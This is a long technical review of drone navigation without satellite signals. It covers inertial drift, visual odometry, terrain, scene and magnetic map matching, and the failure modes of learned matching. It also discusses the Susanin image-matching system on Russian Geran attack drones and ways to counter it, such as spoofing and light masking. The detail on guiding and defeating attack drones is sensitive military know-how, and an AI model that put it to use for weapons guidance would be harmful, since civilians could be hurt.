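Even the most accurate inertial units need other measurements to correct them on a long flight. In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) tested a strategic-grade unit, the most accurate class, on a crewed Cessna in Australia. With only an airspeed sensor to correct it, the unit's position was wrong by 19.3 kilometres after 365 kilometres. Unmeasured wind probably explains much of this error, since a wind of 5 metres per second carries an aircraft 18 kilometres in an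 hour without changing its airspeed. When the unit received the aircraft's velocity in all three dimensions, the error over the same distance was 319 metres.

### Visual-inertial odometry

A camera can supply some of that missing velocity. The software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a roof, finds them again in the next and calculates how the camera must have moved. For a camera pointing straight down at flat ground,

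movement = height × shift in the image / focal length

where the shift and the focal length are both in pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a shift of 10 pixels means 1 metre of movement from a height of 50 metres, but 2 metres from a height of 100. A single camera therefore can't distinguish a short movement close to the ground from a longer one higher up. The motion sensors settle this because they measure acceleration in real units. In return, the camera limits their drift by showing when the drone is not moving.

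The remaining error grows mainly with distance. If the software overestimates every movement by 2%, it is wrong by 20 metres after a kilometre. A heading error of 1 degree adds about 17 metres sideways over the same distance. A drone can remove the accumulated error when it returns to a place it has already seen and recognises it, but this doesn't work on a one-way route.

*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a German competition that banned satellite navigation. The drones had to follow a 9-kilometre course around an airbase in Bavaria while staying within 25 metres of the ground. None of the nine teams finished, and only three flew more than 100 metres autonomously. The greatest difficulty was getting reliable odometry. Werner and colleagues won with flights of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres, in which odometry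 and a compass gave typical errors of 8 to 53 metres. The drift increased sharply when the mount that protected the camera and motion sensors from vibration failed.

### Terrain-referenced navigation

The classic form of terrain-referenced navigation, which some cruise missiles use, compares a series of ground elevations with a stored map. The aircraft finds each elevation by subtracting its measured height above the ground from its altitude. Suppose it measures elevations of 112, 118, 131 and 127 metres at four points. Along one possible path, the map gives 110, 119, 130 and 128 metres, so the squared differences add up to 7. Along another, the map gives 112, 113, 115 and 120 metres, and the squared differences add up to 330. The first path is a much better match. Over flat ground, every path would match about equally well.

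Werner and colleagues adapted this idea to low flight among buildings and trees. Their drone scanned its surroundings with a laser, and software turned the scan into a height map 30 to 60 metres across. The software kept only the edges where the height changed by more than 5 metres and looked for the same pattern in a map made from public survey data. An error in the drone's altitude adds the same amount to every height, so it does not change the edges.

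The software tracked many possible positions at once. It moved them all according to the odometry, gave more weight to those where the edges matched, and used the centre of the largest cluster as the drone's position. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the six competition flights.

| Surroundings | Distance flown | Odometry and compass | With height matching |
|---|---|---|---|
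| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

With matching, the error stayed at around 10 metres whether the odometry had drifted a little or a lot. In two flights the odometry alone did slightly better, but the difference is too small to mean much. The organisers did not allow satellite receivers, so the researchers reconstructed the true path from recognisable landmarks, which they could place to within about 5 metres.

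A separate test used accurate satellite positions for comparison. The researchers deliberately gave the software a starting position about 32 metres from the drone's true position, and by the end of the flight the error had fallen to about 4 metres. Odometry could not have corrected the error, because it measures only changes in position.

These flights averaged under 2 metres per second. Werner and colleagues explain that the small local height map limited the speed. A delivery drone flying at 20 metres per second would cross a 60-metre map in three seconds.

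### Scene matching

Scene matching does something similar with photographs. It usually has three steps:

1. The software uses dead reckoning to choose which part of the map to search.
2. It finds the stored aerial or satellite images that look most like the camera image.
3. It matches individual points in the two images and calculates where the camera must have been.

The first step connects the two kinds of navigation. In the earlier example, the position error grew from 18 metres after one minute to 1.8 kilometres after ten, a hundredfold increase. This makes the area to search 10,000 times as large, so the search takes longer and is more likely to include places that look alike.

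Height also affects accuracy. A 1-degree error in the software's estimate of the camera's tilt shifts the calculated position by less than 2 metres for a drone 100 metres up, but by about 52 metres for one at 3,000 metres. Flying very low causes a different problem, because the camera captures walls and the undersides of trees while the satellite image shows roofs and treetops. Some teams at the German competition tried matching satellite images, and Werner and colleagues report that it was highly unreliable at such low altitudes.

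Matching a single slanted photograph is still difficult. *SatFix* (2026) tested a trained system on 45,306 recorded drone images, not in flight. Its median error was about 46 metres, compared with 69 metres for the strongest competing system. About 35% of its positions were within 25 metres of the true one, but 34% were more than 100 metres off. Each position came from one image, so a drone that combined successive fixes with odometry could probably do better, as long as the errors were not all in the same direction.

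Published average position errors can leave out the worst errors, so a low average does not rule out very large ones. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts a fix as successful if it is within 25 metres. It treats any error above 50 metres as drift and calculates the average from the rest of the flight.

A drone can also find its position by comparing the shapes of buildings in its camera image with a map of building outlines, which requires no stored photographs. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes a system that does this without a compass heading. Because the method needs buildings, it suits towns better than open country.

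### Magnetic map matching

Magnetic map matching uses small variations in the Earth's magnetic field caused by the rocks below. Muradoğlu and colleagues put the main field at about 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla, and the useful variations at only 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres. The field also changes by about 100 nanotesla over a day, and interference from the aircraft can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the variations. The software has to remove the main field, the daily change and the interference before it compares the measurements with a map.

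The accuracy of a single reading depends on how quickly the field changes from place to place:

position error ≈ field error / change in field per kilometre

If the magnetic field changes by 10 nanotesla per kilometre and the map and sensor have a combined error of 3 nanotesla, the position error is about 300 metres in the direction of the change. A single reading gives no information about the position at right angles to that direction. As the drone moves, further readings narrow down where it could be.

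In the Australian trials, Muradoğlu and colleagues used magnetic matching to reduce the inertial error from 19.3 kilometres to 515 metres on a flight with airspeed only. Their best result was an error of 22 metres, but that set-up used velocity in three dimensions, and its inertial error was only 319 metres without magnetic matching. The paper uses the airspeed-only flights as its example of complete satellite denial, so 515 metres is a fairer guide than 22 metres to performance under jamming. On a 580-kilometre flight at a higher altitude, also with airspeed only, the error was about 2 kilometres.

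The researchers work for Q-CTRL, which makes the system. Australia has a detailed national magnetic map, but the researchers acknowledge that public global maps have a resolution of only about 3 kilometres and can have large errors. The smallest complete version of the equipment takes up about 4 litres. The paper says this may fit a fixed-wing drone, but it would not fit a small quadcopter.

Smaller aircraft would have to use weaker sensors. In *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, Lemonwala and Niure Kandel (2026) simulated several kinds of sensor using magnetic and inertial recordings from a Cessna flying near Ottawa. The average error was about 60 to 75 metres with a sensitive sensor and a good map, but about 300 metres with the best fixed setting of a weak sensor that a small drone might carry. Adjusting the weak sensor in flight to suit the field predicted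 by the map reduced the error to about 220 metres. A real small drone would probably do worse, because the Cessna had a much better inertial unit than such a drone could carry.

### Ranging between drones

Drones can also measure their distances from one another by radio. These distances determine the shape of the group but not its location. Suppose drone B is 100 metres east of drone A, and drone C is 80 metres from A and 60 metres from B. C must be 64 metres east of A and either 48 metres north or 48 metres south of the line between A and B. The distances would also stay the same if the whole group moved or turned, so some of the drones need an absolute position fix, like the anchors in Park and Yoo's test.

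A camera gives a good direction to a nearby drone but a poorer distance, which the software can estimate from the drone's apparent size:

distance = focal length × true width / width in the image

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a drone half a metre wide appears 5 pixels wide at 50 metres. If the software measures 4 pixels instead, it calculates a distance of 62.5 metres. A one-pixel error changes the calculated distance much less at close range.

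Ranging can still reduce drift. If four drones have independent position errors of 20 metres and know their relative positions exactly, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 20 / √4 = 10 metres. Averaging does not help if the wind has caused the same error in all four estimates.

### Which steps use a trained network?

Trained networks have the largest role in scene matching. A network can reduce each image to a descriptor, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same place even if the light or angle differs. The software then searches for the stored image with the closest descriptor. Other networks describe individual points in an image or match points between images. *Hierarchical Image Matching* compared point matching using SIFT, a hand-designed method, with point matching using SuperPoint, a trained network. In some systems, a network calculates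 the position directly, without a search.

The flight results depended much less on learning. The trained network on Werner and colleagues' drone only detected the red flags marking the waypoints, while hand-written software handled odometry, height matching and position estimation. The team considered learned map matching accurate but too demanding for a small drone's computer. Muradoğlu and colleagues likewise used a physical model of the aircraft's magnetism, which the software adjusted in flight, instead of a network trained beforehand.

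A learned policy can use a position from any of these methods because the state estimator supplies it in the same form. But a policy that does not receive the estimator's uncertainty cannot distinguish a position based on a recent fix from one based on ten minutes of dead reckoning.

### Image matching on Russian attack drones

Russia has fitted two of its jet-powered attack drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, with a scene-matching system called Susanin. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, described it in October 2026. NV's *Russia equips Geran drones with optical navigation resistant to GPS jamming* reports that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence separately disclosed details on 5 October. According to the agency, Susanin compares images from an onboard camera with stored reference images, and on the Geran-4 it works alongside satellite and inertial navigation.

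*БПЛА "Герань" получила систему навигации "Сусанин"* (Есина, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, also supports the claim. Published in late September, it cites military channels as saying that a new version of the Geran-5 has the Susanin system, which it compares to the image matching on the Kh-101 cruise missile.

The evidence that Russia uses Susanin is therefore fairly strong, but there is little evidence of how accurate it is. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, attributes an accuracy of "within a few metres" to Russian sources but gives no test results. She also lists conditions in which Susanin works poorly, such as fog and darkness. None of these reports gives the share of Geran drones that carry it.

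A drone that flies by terrain images may still be vulnerable to electronic warfare if it also uses satellite data. Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare does not affect such a drone, which is true of its camera. But according to a Russian Telegram channel that Kryzhanivska cites, satellite data help narrow the area in which Susanin searches for a match. If so, a false satellite position could make it search the wrong part of the map, unless the software detected the error first.

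Other claims come only from Beskrestnov. He says Russia had already used similar technology on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones. He expects more of it on long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

*Глаз дрона* (Леонова, 2026), an August article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports that Russian engineers had presented a related drone navigation system based on visual odometry. A presentation is weaker evidence that such systems are in use. If this one uses odometry alone, its error would accumulate, as in the German competition.

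### Compasses and magnetic maps in the war

A magnetometer, an instrument that measures magnetic fields, can serve as a compass or find a position by map matching, and reports about Russian drones often don't distinguish between the two uses. A compass uses the direction of the main field. In Ukraine, the horizontal part of that field is roughly 20,000 nanotesla, so a sideways error of 350 nanotesla turns the compass by only 1 degree. The same error would be several times larger than the variations that map matching relies on, so a cheap sensor can be a good compass but useless for finding a position.

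The simplest example is the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone. Udinmwen (2026), in *This $2 low-tech upgrade*, reported in July that Russia had added a $2 compass to the drone to help it stay on course without satellites. A compass can keep the drone pointing the right way, but a crosswind of 5 metres per second would still push it 300 metres sideways in a minute. The headline's description of the drone as "almost unjammable" is therefore an exaggeration if it means that the drone can still determine its position.

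In October, Ukrainian officials reported magnetometers on Geran drones:

- On 7 October, Katola (2026), in *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*, reported Ukrainian intelligence's finding that a sensor on the Geran-4 reduces gyroscope drift. That is a compass's job.
- On 22 October, Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, described Defence Ministry researchers who had recovered a magnetometer a week or two earlier. They were still investigating its purpose and whether Russia might use it on a large scale.
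- On 28 October, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions policy, said that specialists had found magnetometers in the drones' tails and vertical stabilisers. He did not specify the type, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Geran Drones With Magnetometers for Improved Navigation* (2026), which itself compares the sensor to an electronic compass.

The Russian commentator Yuri Knutov makes a more ambitious claim in *Военный эксперт рассказал о применении магнитометра при разработке новых дронов* (Мулько, 2026), published by the Russian news service Vesti. He says that the magnetometer lets a drone follow a route on a map of the Earth's magnetic field, and that this makes electronic warfare useless. He offers no measurements.

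The sensor's location doesn't show whether it is a compass or is used for map matching. Designers put compasses away from motors and electronics to reduce interference, and Muradoğlu and colleagues suggest a tail cone or wingtips for map matching for the same reason. But the intelligence agency's description fits a compass. Knutov's version is also less likely because Beskrestnov later said, in early December, that Russia had begun to study navigation by the magnetic field. h.ua's digest of Ukrainian news, *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів і ракет* (2026), adds that this would require a lot of magnetometer data. The digest's three sources and Stanovych (2026), in *Russia’s newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, all report the claim from the same adviser, so they don't confirm it independently.

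### Western and Ukrainian equivalents

Western armed forces have used scene matching for decades. Kryzhanivska compares Susanin to DSMAC, the image-matching system on American Tomahawk cruise missiles, and says the Russian version is simplified to save weight and power. The use of scene matching on much cheaper aircraft is new.

Western magnetic navigation appears to be further along than the Russian study Beskrestnov describes. Lemonwala and Niure Kandel cite a real-time test on a military transport aircraft and a flight test on a Group 3 drone, a US military category for drones weighing up to about 600 kilograms. Neither test shows that any force relies on the method in combat.

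Ukraine's systems are harder to compare from these reports, because Ukrainian officials publish what they find in captured Russian drones but have good reason not to describe their own in the same detail. The public record therefore probably makes Russia's adoption look more one-sided than it is.

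## When do learned camera and terrain methods fail?

Scene matching fails when the ground no longer looks like the stored map, or when it differs from the images used to train the network. The second problem is a distribution shift, and retraining may help. Retraining does not fix an outdated map, because even a perfectly trained network cannot match a building that no longer exists. Either problem can leave the drone without a position fix, or give it a wrong one that the software reports as reliable.

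### Why a wrong fix is worse than no fix

The software has to find distinctive features in the camera image, match them to the map and check whether the result is reliable. If it finds too few features, it usually reports no fix, and the drone continues by dead reckoning. Scattered wrong matches are also fairly harmless, because a common confidence test counts how many matched points are consistent with a single camera position, and random mismatches rarely are.

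A test that counts how many matches support the same position fails when the wrong matches agree with each other. If a drone flies over identical fields, each 60 metres wide, the software may match every point to the same point one field over. All the matches then support one position, 60 metres from the true one, and the count is as high as for a correct fix. Spoofed satellite distances likewise pass a receiver's internal check because they all fit a single false position.

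A wrong fix can also lock out later correct ones. Suppose that after some dead reckoning the state estimator's position has a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the designer has assigned map fixes one of 5 metres. With a limit of three standard deviations, the consistency check accepts any fix within

3 × √(30² + 5²) ≈ 91 metres

The filter accepts a wrong fix 80 metres away. This moves the estimate by about 78 metres and cuts the stated uncertainty to about 5 metres, which lowers the distance limit for accepting the next fix to about 21 metres. If a correct fix arrives immediately afterwards, the filter rejects it. Without the wrong fix, the estimate would have stayed uncertain and the filter would have accepted the correct one.

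A learned policy receives a wrong fix from a camera or terrain method as ordinary coordinates, just as it would under spoofing, and the low stated uncertainty makes the fix look trustworthy. The main difference is that the error is accidental and may disappear at the next landmark, whereas a spoofer can sustain an error and steer it.

Learned camera methods can occasionally give a position that is wrong by kilometres. *OrthoTrack* (Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier system, OrthoLoC, on drone images from Changsha, China. OrthoLoC's median error was 1.09 metres, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors much more weight, was 1,958 metres. An error of 20 kilometres on one image in a hundred would produce a similar figure.

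The table lists the step that usually fails first in each condition. The entries for smoke, cloud and shelling are inferred from how the methods work, not from test results.

| Condition | Step that usually fails first | More likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Snow over open ground | Finding features | No fix, and faster odometry drift |
| Other seasonal change | Matching | No fix or a wrong fix |
| Night, ordinary camera | Finding features | No fix |
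| Night, thermal camera | Matching | No fix or a wrong fix |
| Thick smoke or cloud | Finding features | No fix |
| Steeply tilted camera | Matching | Wrong fix |
| Very high flight | Matching | Less accurate fix |
| Open water | Finding features | No fix |
| Repetitive fields or forest | Judging confidence | Confident wrong fix |
| Old map | Matching, then judging confidence | Confident wrong fix |
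| Ground changed by shelling | Matching | No fix or a wrong fix |

### Season and snow

Snow covers the small details that visual odometry follows from one image to the next. *One year in a forest* (2026) compares summer and winter recordings from a vehicle in a subarctic forest. On winter images alone, one odometry program detected fewer than 50 features per image on average, and its drift exceeded 7%. Where at least 60% of the data came from summer, the drift was about 5%. The paper attributes most of the winter drift to the flat, featureless snow surface, and the effect was weaker on ploughed roads. The result applies best to open country, because a drone above a town would still see streets and buildings.

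Snow also makes the ground look different from the map. *Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (2025) tested this with a ground vehicle whose software converts its surroundings into a view from above. When the software matched colours directly to a satellite image, the position error was 8.4 metres in summer and 18.6 metres in winter. When it compared the layout of the roads instead, the winter error was 3.8 metres, because snow changes the colour of almost everything but doesn't change the road layout. The method would presumably do worse where deep snow hides the roads.

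For aircraft, *VISTA* (2025) compares pairs of flights along the same path with cameras pointing straight down. The pairs range from two summer flights to one flight in late spring and one in summer. The existing methods it tested got much worse as the seasons looked less alike. They also discarded stretches over water for lack of features, so they at least did not report a wrong position there.

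### Night and thermal cameras

An ordinary camera often loses too much detail at night for matching, as *Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* (2026) notes. A thermal camera still works in the dark because it measures the infrared radiation that objects give off, but its images are hard to match with satellite photographs, which record reflected sunlight. A road that is darker than the field beside it in the photograph may be brighter in the thermal image because it has stayed warm. Shapes such as road junctions and building outlines differ less between the two images than brightness does.

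Thermal images also vary over the day as surfaces heat and cool. *SCC-Loc* (2026) therefore includes a test set of 11,890 thermal drone images taken by day and night, over towns and countryside, from heights of 300 to 350 metres. These are matched against ordinary satellite photographs.

It is hard to measure how much of the difficulty comes from darkness. Researchers have often trained a network on daytime images from one collection and tested it on infrared images from another. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark and Modality-Adaptive Network*, point out that such tests change the places and recording conditions as well as the type of camera, so a low score could come from any of these.

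Xu and colleagues' collection has an ordinary aerial image, an infrared aerial image and a satellite image of each of 8,820 places, divided into cropland, forest, towns and coast. Researchers can therefore switch cameras while keeping the place the same, which removes most of the confusion between the effects of camera and place. Xu and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary and infrared images together, and it outperformed earlier methods on this collection. All the places lie along one stretch of Hainan, a tropical island in southern China, so the results provide little evidence about performance over snow or the fields of eastern Europe.

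### Smoke, cloud, height and angle

Thick cloud or smoke hides the ground features, so the drone will probably get no position fix. Thin smoke could cause more trouble for odometry, because software that follows the edges of a drifting plume may register the plume's movement as the drone's own. The motion sensors should reveal a large discrepancy but might miss one that builds slowly.

Test results are better for height and camera angle. OrthoTrack, a system by Dhaouadi and colleagues, matches occasional video frames to an aerial photograph and follows the matched points through the frames in between. It uses networks that other researchers trained and does not retrain them for each place. The main tests used realistic video rendered from a detailed three-dimensional model of Berlin, so the true camera position was known exactly.

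Dhaouadi and colleagues found that errors were worst when the camera pointed more than 70 degrees away from straight down, so that its images showed the fronts of buildings while the map showed their roofs. Above 800 metres the typical error rose to 2.7 metres, because the camera's images were less detailed than the map. Failures also came from repetitive lane markings on low flights along roads, and from parks and suburbs with few distinctive features.

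Over 35 rendered flights, the system failed to return a position for only 166 of 63,629 frames (0.26%), so it seldom gave any warning this way. An operator who treated every returned position as reliable would therefore have missed most of the bad ones.

### Places that look alike

Repetitive ground is dangerous because the software can match many features well, but to the wrong place. Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, simulated a drone that starts at an unknown position and must reach a known goal using only a downward-facing camera and an old map. Their software tracks many possible positions at once, like the height-matching software at the German competition, but weights each one by how closely the map at that position resembles the camera image.

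The possible positions quickly converged on the true one over built-up land, but over unbroken forest they kept converging on wrong places that looked similar. Tracking several possibilities still helps, because the software can wait for a distinctive landmark before choosing one.

A policy that expects a single position is hard to use when the software finds several likely ones. If two places 200 metres apart are equally likely, their average is 100 metres from both, and the drone is almost certainly not there. Gao and colleagues used the average anyway, because their simulation had no obstacles and a temporary error only made the route longer. Where a collision is possible, they recommend an estimate that stays close to one of the likely positions, or a separate safety rule.

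Terrain-referenced navigation has the same weakness over flat ground.

### How much does the age of the map matter?

Dhaouadi and colleagues flew the same simulated routes over Berlin with aerial photographs from six different years, keeping the map of surface heights unchanged.

| Year of photograph | Buildings fully corrected? | Typical error | Frames within 1 metre and 1 degree |
|---|---|---|---|
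| 2025 | Yes | 0.33 m | 91% |
| 2023 | Yes | 0.44 m | 89% |
| 2020 | Yes | 0.65 m | 78% |
| 2016 | No | 26 m | 15% |
| 2013 | Yes | 2.3 m | 57% |
| 2011 | No | 103 m | 9% |

The 2013 photograph did far better than the one from 2016, so age alone does not explain these results. In an ordinary aerial photograph, tall buildings appear to lean away from the camera, which puts their roofs in the wrong place on the map. The better photographs had been corrected for this. Among the four corrected photographs, the error still rose steadily with age, from 0.33 to 2.3 metres. Dhaouadi and colleagues attribute this to new buildings and changes in vegetation, such as trees in full leaf that hide road markings.

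The paper also claims accuracy to within a metre across 14 years of maps, but its figures support this only for the three newest of the six photographs. The figures come from ten test flights over one city that was not at war.

Gao and colleagues tested much larger changes. One set of images covers 100 sites in Switzerland, each photographed twice, usually about three years apart. The other pairs satellite images from before and after natural disasters, and the drone has to navigate the damaged area using the earlier image as its map. A flight succeeded if the drone reached its goal without leaving the map or flying more than twice the direct distance.

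| Method | Success with ordinary ageing | Success after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Odometry and map matching, one position estimate | 51% | 8% |
| Learned policy, eight possible headings | 74% | 36% |
| Learned policy, any heading | 76% | 34% |
| Many possible positions, flying straight towards the goal | 91% | 60% |

The method that relies on a single position estimate failed almost completely after disasters. Gao and colleagues explain that where buildings have disappeared, the matching software still returns a position, and the system has no other estimate to check it against. The learned policies' success rate fell by more than half even though the researchers trained them for each environment, so retraining did not make up for the missing landmarks.

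Some of the drop may come from differences in place and image size between the two sets rather than from disaster damage. The simulated camera images were cut from aerial and satellite photographs, without the tilt or blur of a real drone's camera, so success rates in both columns would probably be lower on real flights.

### When more images make the error worse

Gao and colleagues also work out when further camera images help. The average evidence that one image provides against a wrong position is

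D = (mismatch between the image and the map at the wrong position) − (mismatch at the true position)

They measure each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Zongo and colleagues did for action probabilities. Suppose the mismatch is 0.8 at the wrong position and 0.3 at the true one, where it isn't zero because the map is slightly old. Each image then adds an average of 0.5 to the natural log of the odds favoring the true position over the wrong one. After ten images, those odds have typically grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

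If damage raises the mismatch at the true position to 0.9, D becomes −0.1, and each new image counts slightly against the true position. After ten images, the odds have shifted towards the wrong position by a factor of about 2.7. Averaging over more images therefore makes the software more confident in the wrong position.

A detour to find better landmarks does not help if the whole area has changed this much, because the map lacks the necessary information everywhere. A detour could help where a featureless route passes close to distinctive ground, such as a coastline beside open water, but neither set of images included that case. On the Swiss images, the manoeuvres the researchers added to find landmarks slowed flights without raising the success rate.

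### Ground changed by shelling

No published study appears to have tested drone map matching over ground damaged by shelling. The disaster images are the closest substitute, but a flood or storm usually happens once, so a new survey can update the map. Shelling can change the same area again within days of a survey.

Craters might cause either kind of failure. They add sharp edges that are not on the map, which could leave too few correct matches for a fix. A heavily cratered field might also resemble many others, which could produce a wrong fix. Roads and rivers often survive in some form, so matching them may work better than matching buildings. But the 60% success rate is for areas hit by natural disasters and can't be assumed to hold over a front line.

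### Regions absent from training

A network may also fail in a new region even when the map is up to date. *Enhancing Cross-View Geo-Localization Generalization via Global-Local Consistency and Geometric Equivariance* (2025) trained a network on one public collection of drone and satellite images, University-1652, and tested it on another, SUES-200. For drone images taken from a height of 300 metres, the network's first choice of satellite image was correct 57.5% of the time. When the two collections were swapped, the first choice was correct 43.1% of the time.

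The network did better than competing methods in the same test, but its first choice was still wrong about half the time, which makes it a poor basis for navigation unless other evidence can reject the wrong choices. The figures do not isolate the error caused by the new region, because the collections also differ in how their images were made and in how many places the network has to choose between.

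Dhaouadi and colleagues' comparison of matching networks gives clearer evidence about training because they changed only the network in OrthoTrack. GIM is a training method that uses images from more varied sources.

| Matching network | Flights with at least one position | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with LightGlue | 10% | 0.4 m, in those flights only |
| DKM, original training | 47% | 675 m |
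| DKM, GIM training | 100% | 0.5 m |
| RoMa, original training | 95% | 243 m |
| RoMa, GIM training | 100% | 1.2 m |

SuperPoint mostly failed safely, by returning no position. The original RoMa nearly always returned one, but it was often very wrong, which is more dangerous even though RoMa's success rate looks much better. More varied training almost eliminated these large errors for both DKM and RoMa, but the share of frames within 1 metre and 1 degree fell slightly for RoMa, from 51% to 47%.

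### Image databases and street lights in Ukraine

These weaknesses matter in practice for Ukraine because Russia uses scene matching on attack drones. An expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN in early December 2026 that jamming does not affect optical navigation, but that Russia still needs to build up a database of images to use it on a large scale (*Insensitive to electronic warfare but dependent on databases*, 2026). h.ua also lists weather, light, landscape and the quality of the reference images as limits.

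Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser who described the Susanin system, considers the database less of an obstacle. In October he said that even Google's images of the ground were good enough for basic orientation, according to 24 Kanal's *Дроны, которые не боятся РЭБ* (2026). By December he was warning that Russian drones were filming the terrain "literally daily", as Lenta.ru's *Российским ракетам предрекли переход на неуязвимую навигацию* (2026) reports. The two accounts are compatible, because an old public photograph may be enough to keep a drone roughly on course over unchanged countryside, while accurate fixes over damaged or rebuilt areas need recent images. None of these reports includes test results.

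Beskrestnov has also suggested light masking, which means switching off or dimming lights so that aircraft cannot navigate by them. According to 24 Kanal's *В Україні можуть знову запровадити світломаскування* (2026), he thinks Ukraine would have to consider it again, starting with lights along roads and highways, if Russia fitted Susanin in large numbers. Ukraine introduced similar measures in 2022, which he said were then a response to fear and a lack of understanding.

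According to 24 Kanal's *Україна може повернутися до світломаскування* (2026), a drone's camera can use points of contrast on the ground by day. At night it can see street lamps, stretches of highway and towns, and a lamp that has warmed up also gives off heat.

Switching off the lamps would remove features, so it should mostly cause missing fixes. The effect on a real drone is unknown. A thermal camera might still pick out a road that is warmer than the fields around it, and a drone with good dead reckoning might need only a few fixes on the whole route. It is also unclear how Susanin would match lamps if its reference images are ordinary daytime photographs.

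By mid-November, the Kyiv region was returning to recommendations on light masking. In 24 Kanal's *Російські дрони полюють за новою системою* (2026), the military expert Ivan Kyrychevskyi said there was no clear answer on how well it would work. He added that it could hinder the pilots Ukraine relies on to shoot down drones where ground-based air defence is thin, because they need to see what is below them. He expects light masking to return, perhaps with flexible rules.

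### Which remedies help?

Using newer maps is the most direct way to deal with changed ground, but the Berlin results show that careful correction can matter more than a few years' difference in map age. In a war, the most recent images may come from drones, and a map made from them is only as accurate as the positions the drones recorded. If spoofing shifted those positions by 50 metres, every later position fix from that map could be wrong by the same amount.

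Training on more varied images has the strongest test results, which come from the GIM comparison. It helps a network recognise a place from a new angle or in different light, but the learned policies' results after disasters suggest that it cannot make up for a missing landmark. Rendered images can supply views that would be expensive or dangerous to collect, such as a city from many heights and angles. But Dhaouadi and colleagues used their rendered video to test existing networks, so their results do not show how well a network trained on such video would work on a real drone.

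General-purpose vision models may reduce the need for local training. Gao and colleagues' best method described its images with AnyLoc, which builds on a large pre-trained vision model. The method succeeded in 60% of flights after disasters, even though they did not adapt AnyLoc to either set of images. It is uncertain how much the vision model contributed, because they did not separate its effect from the benefit of tracking many positions.

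Using several types of map is promising because they fail in different conditions. Snow and darkness change a photograph but hardly affect the large height differences that Werner and colleagues matched with a laser scanner. *SASGeo* (2026) proposes matching on roads, buildings, waterways and railways taken from public maps, though its only test so far is synthetic. The maps also share weaknesses, since a destroyed building disappears from the camera image, the height measurements and the building outlines. Agreement between two methods is therefore weaker evidence if both rely on the same landmarks.

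Refusing a doubtful fix adds little error when the drone has good odometry, but a drone with poor odometry cannot refuse fixes for long. Dhaouadi and colleagues simulated gaps in the map and bridged them with visual odometry. The error averaged 0.52 metres during a one-second gap and 1.3 metres during a 15-second gap. Over entire real flights in Hong Kong and Armenia, however, the same odometry program was wrong by about 100 metres, even after the researchers had aligned its path with the true one.

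The designer also has to decide how confident the system must be in a match before accepting it. *VISTA* reports the share of correct matches that a system finds when the threshold is strict enough for 100%, 90% or 80% of the accepted matches to be right. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong fixes but also more correct ones, so the drone spends longer on dead reckoning. A threshold that worked on summer images of one region may accept far more wrong fixes in winter or in another region, because the network's confidence scores can become unreliable along with its matches. Designers therefore need to set the threshold using images with known positions, taken in the conditions in which the drone will fly, and such images are scarce for battlefields.

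## What happens when a coordination policy is given drifting position estimates?

When a group of drones loses satellite navigation and falls back on dead reckoning, each drone's position error grows separately. The coordination policy then receives wrong positions for neighbouring drones, even if every sensor is working normally. Designers can rebuild a shared frame from direct measurements of the drones' relative positions, retrain the policy on drifting positions, or use a policy that needs no coordinates. Small groups have flown with rebuilt frames and with coordinate-free policies, but the flights were short and none of the reports describes active jamming. Retraining a group's policy on realistic drift appears to be untested.

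### Why drift matters more between drones

In training, satellite position errors are usually bounded, and all the drones' positions are in one shared frame. A policy trained on such positions faces a distribution shift when they come from odometry instead, because the errors then grow with distance flown, persist in one direction and change suddenly when a map match corrects them.

Suppose several drones fly 2 kilometres in a formation with 10 metres between neighbours, and each position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance. Each drone's estimate is then 20 metres wrong. If the errors point in independent directions, the error in the relative position of two drones is typically

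√(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 metres

This is almost three times the spacing, so the policy may place a neighbour on the wrong side of its own drone. The figure ranges from 0 to 40 metres depending on the angle between the two errors, but it exceeds 10 metres for about 84% of pairs.

| Distance flown | Error of each drone | Typical error between two drones |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 5 m | 7 m |
| 1 km | 10 m | 14 m |
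| 2 km | 20 m | 28 m |
| 5 km | 50 m | 71 m |

A drift of 1% of the distance flown is fairly good. At the German competition, Werner and colleagues' drone typically had odometry errors of about 0.6 to 4%.

As in the earlier formation, a 20-metre satellite error shared by every drone would cancel out of their relative positions. Ordinary satellite errors are partly shared, since the atmosphere delays the signals to nearby receivers by almost the same amount. Odometry errors can also be similar across drones, for example if every camera has the same calibration fault and the drones fly the same straight route, but designers can't rely on that.

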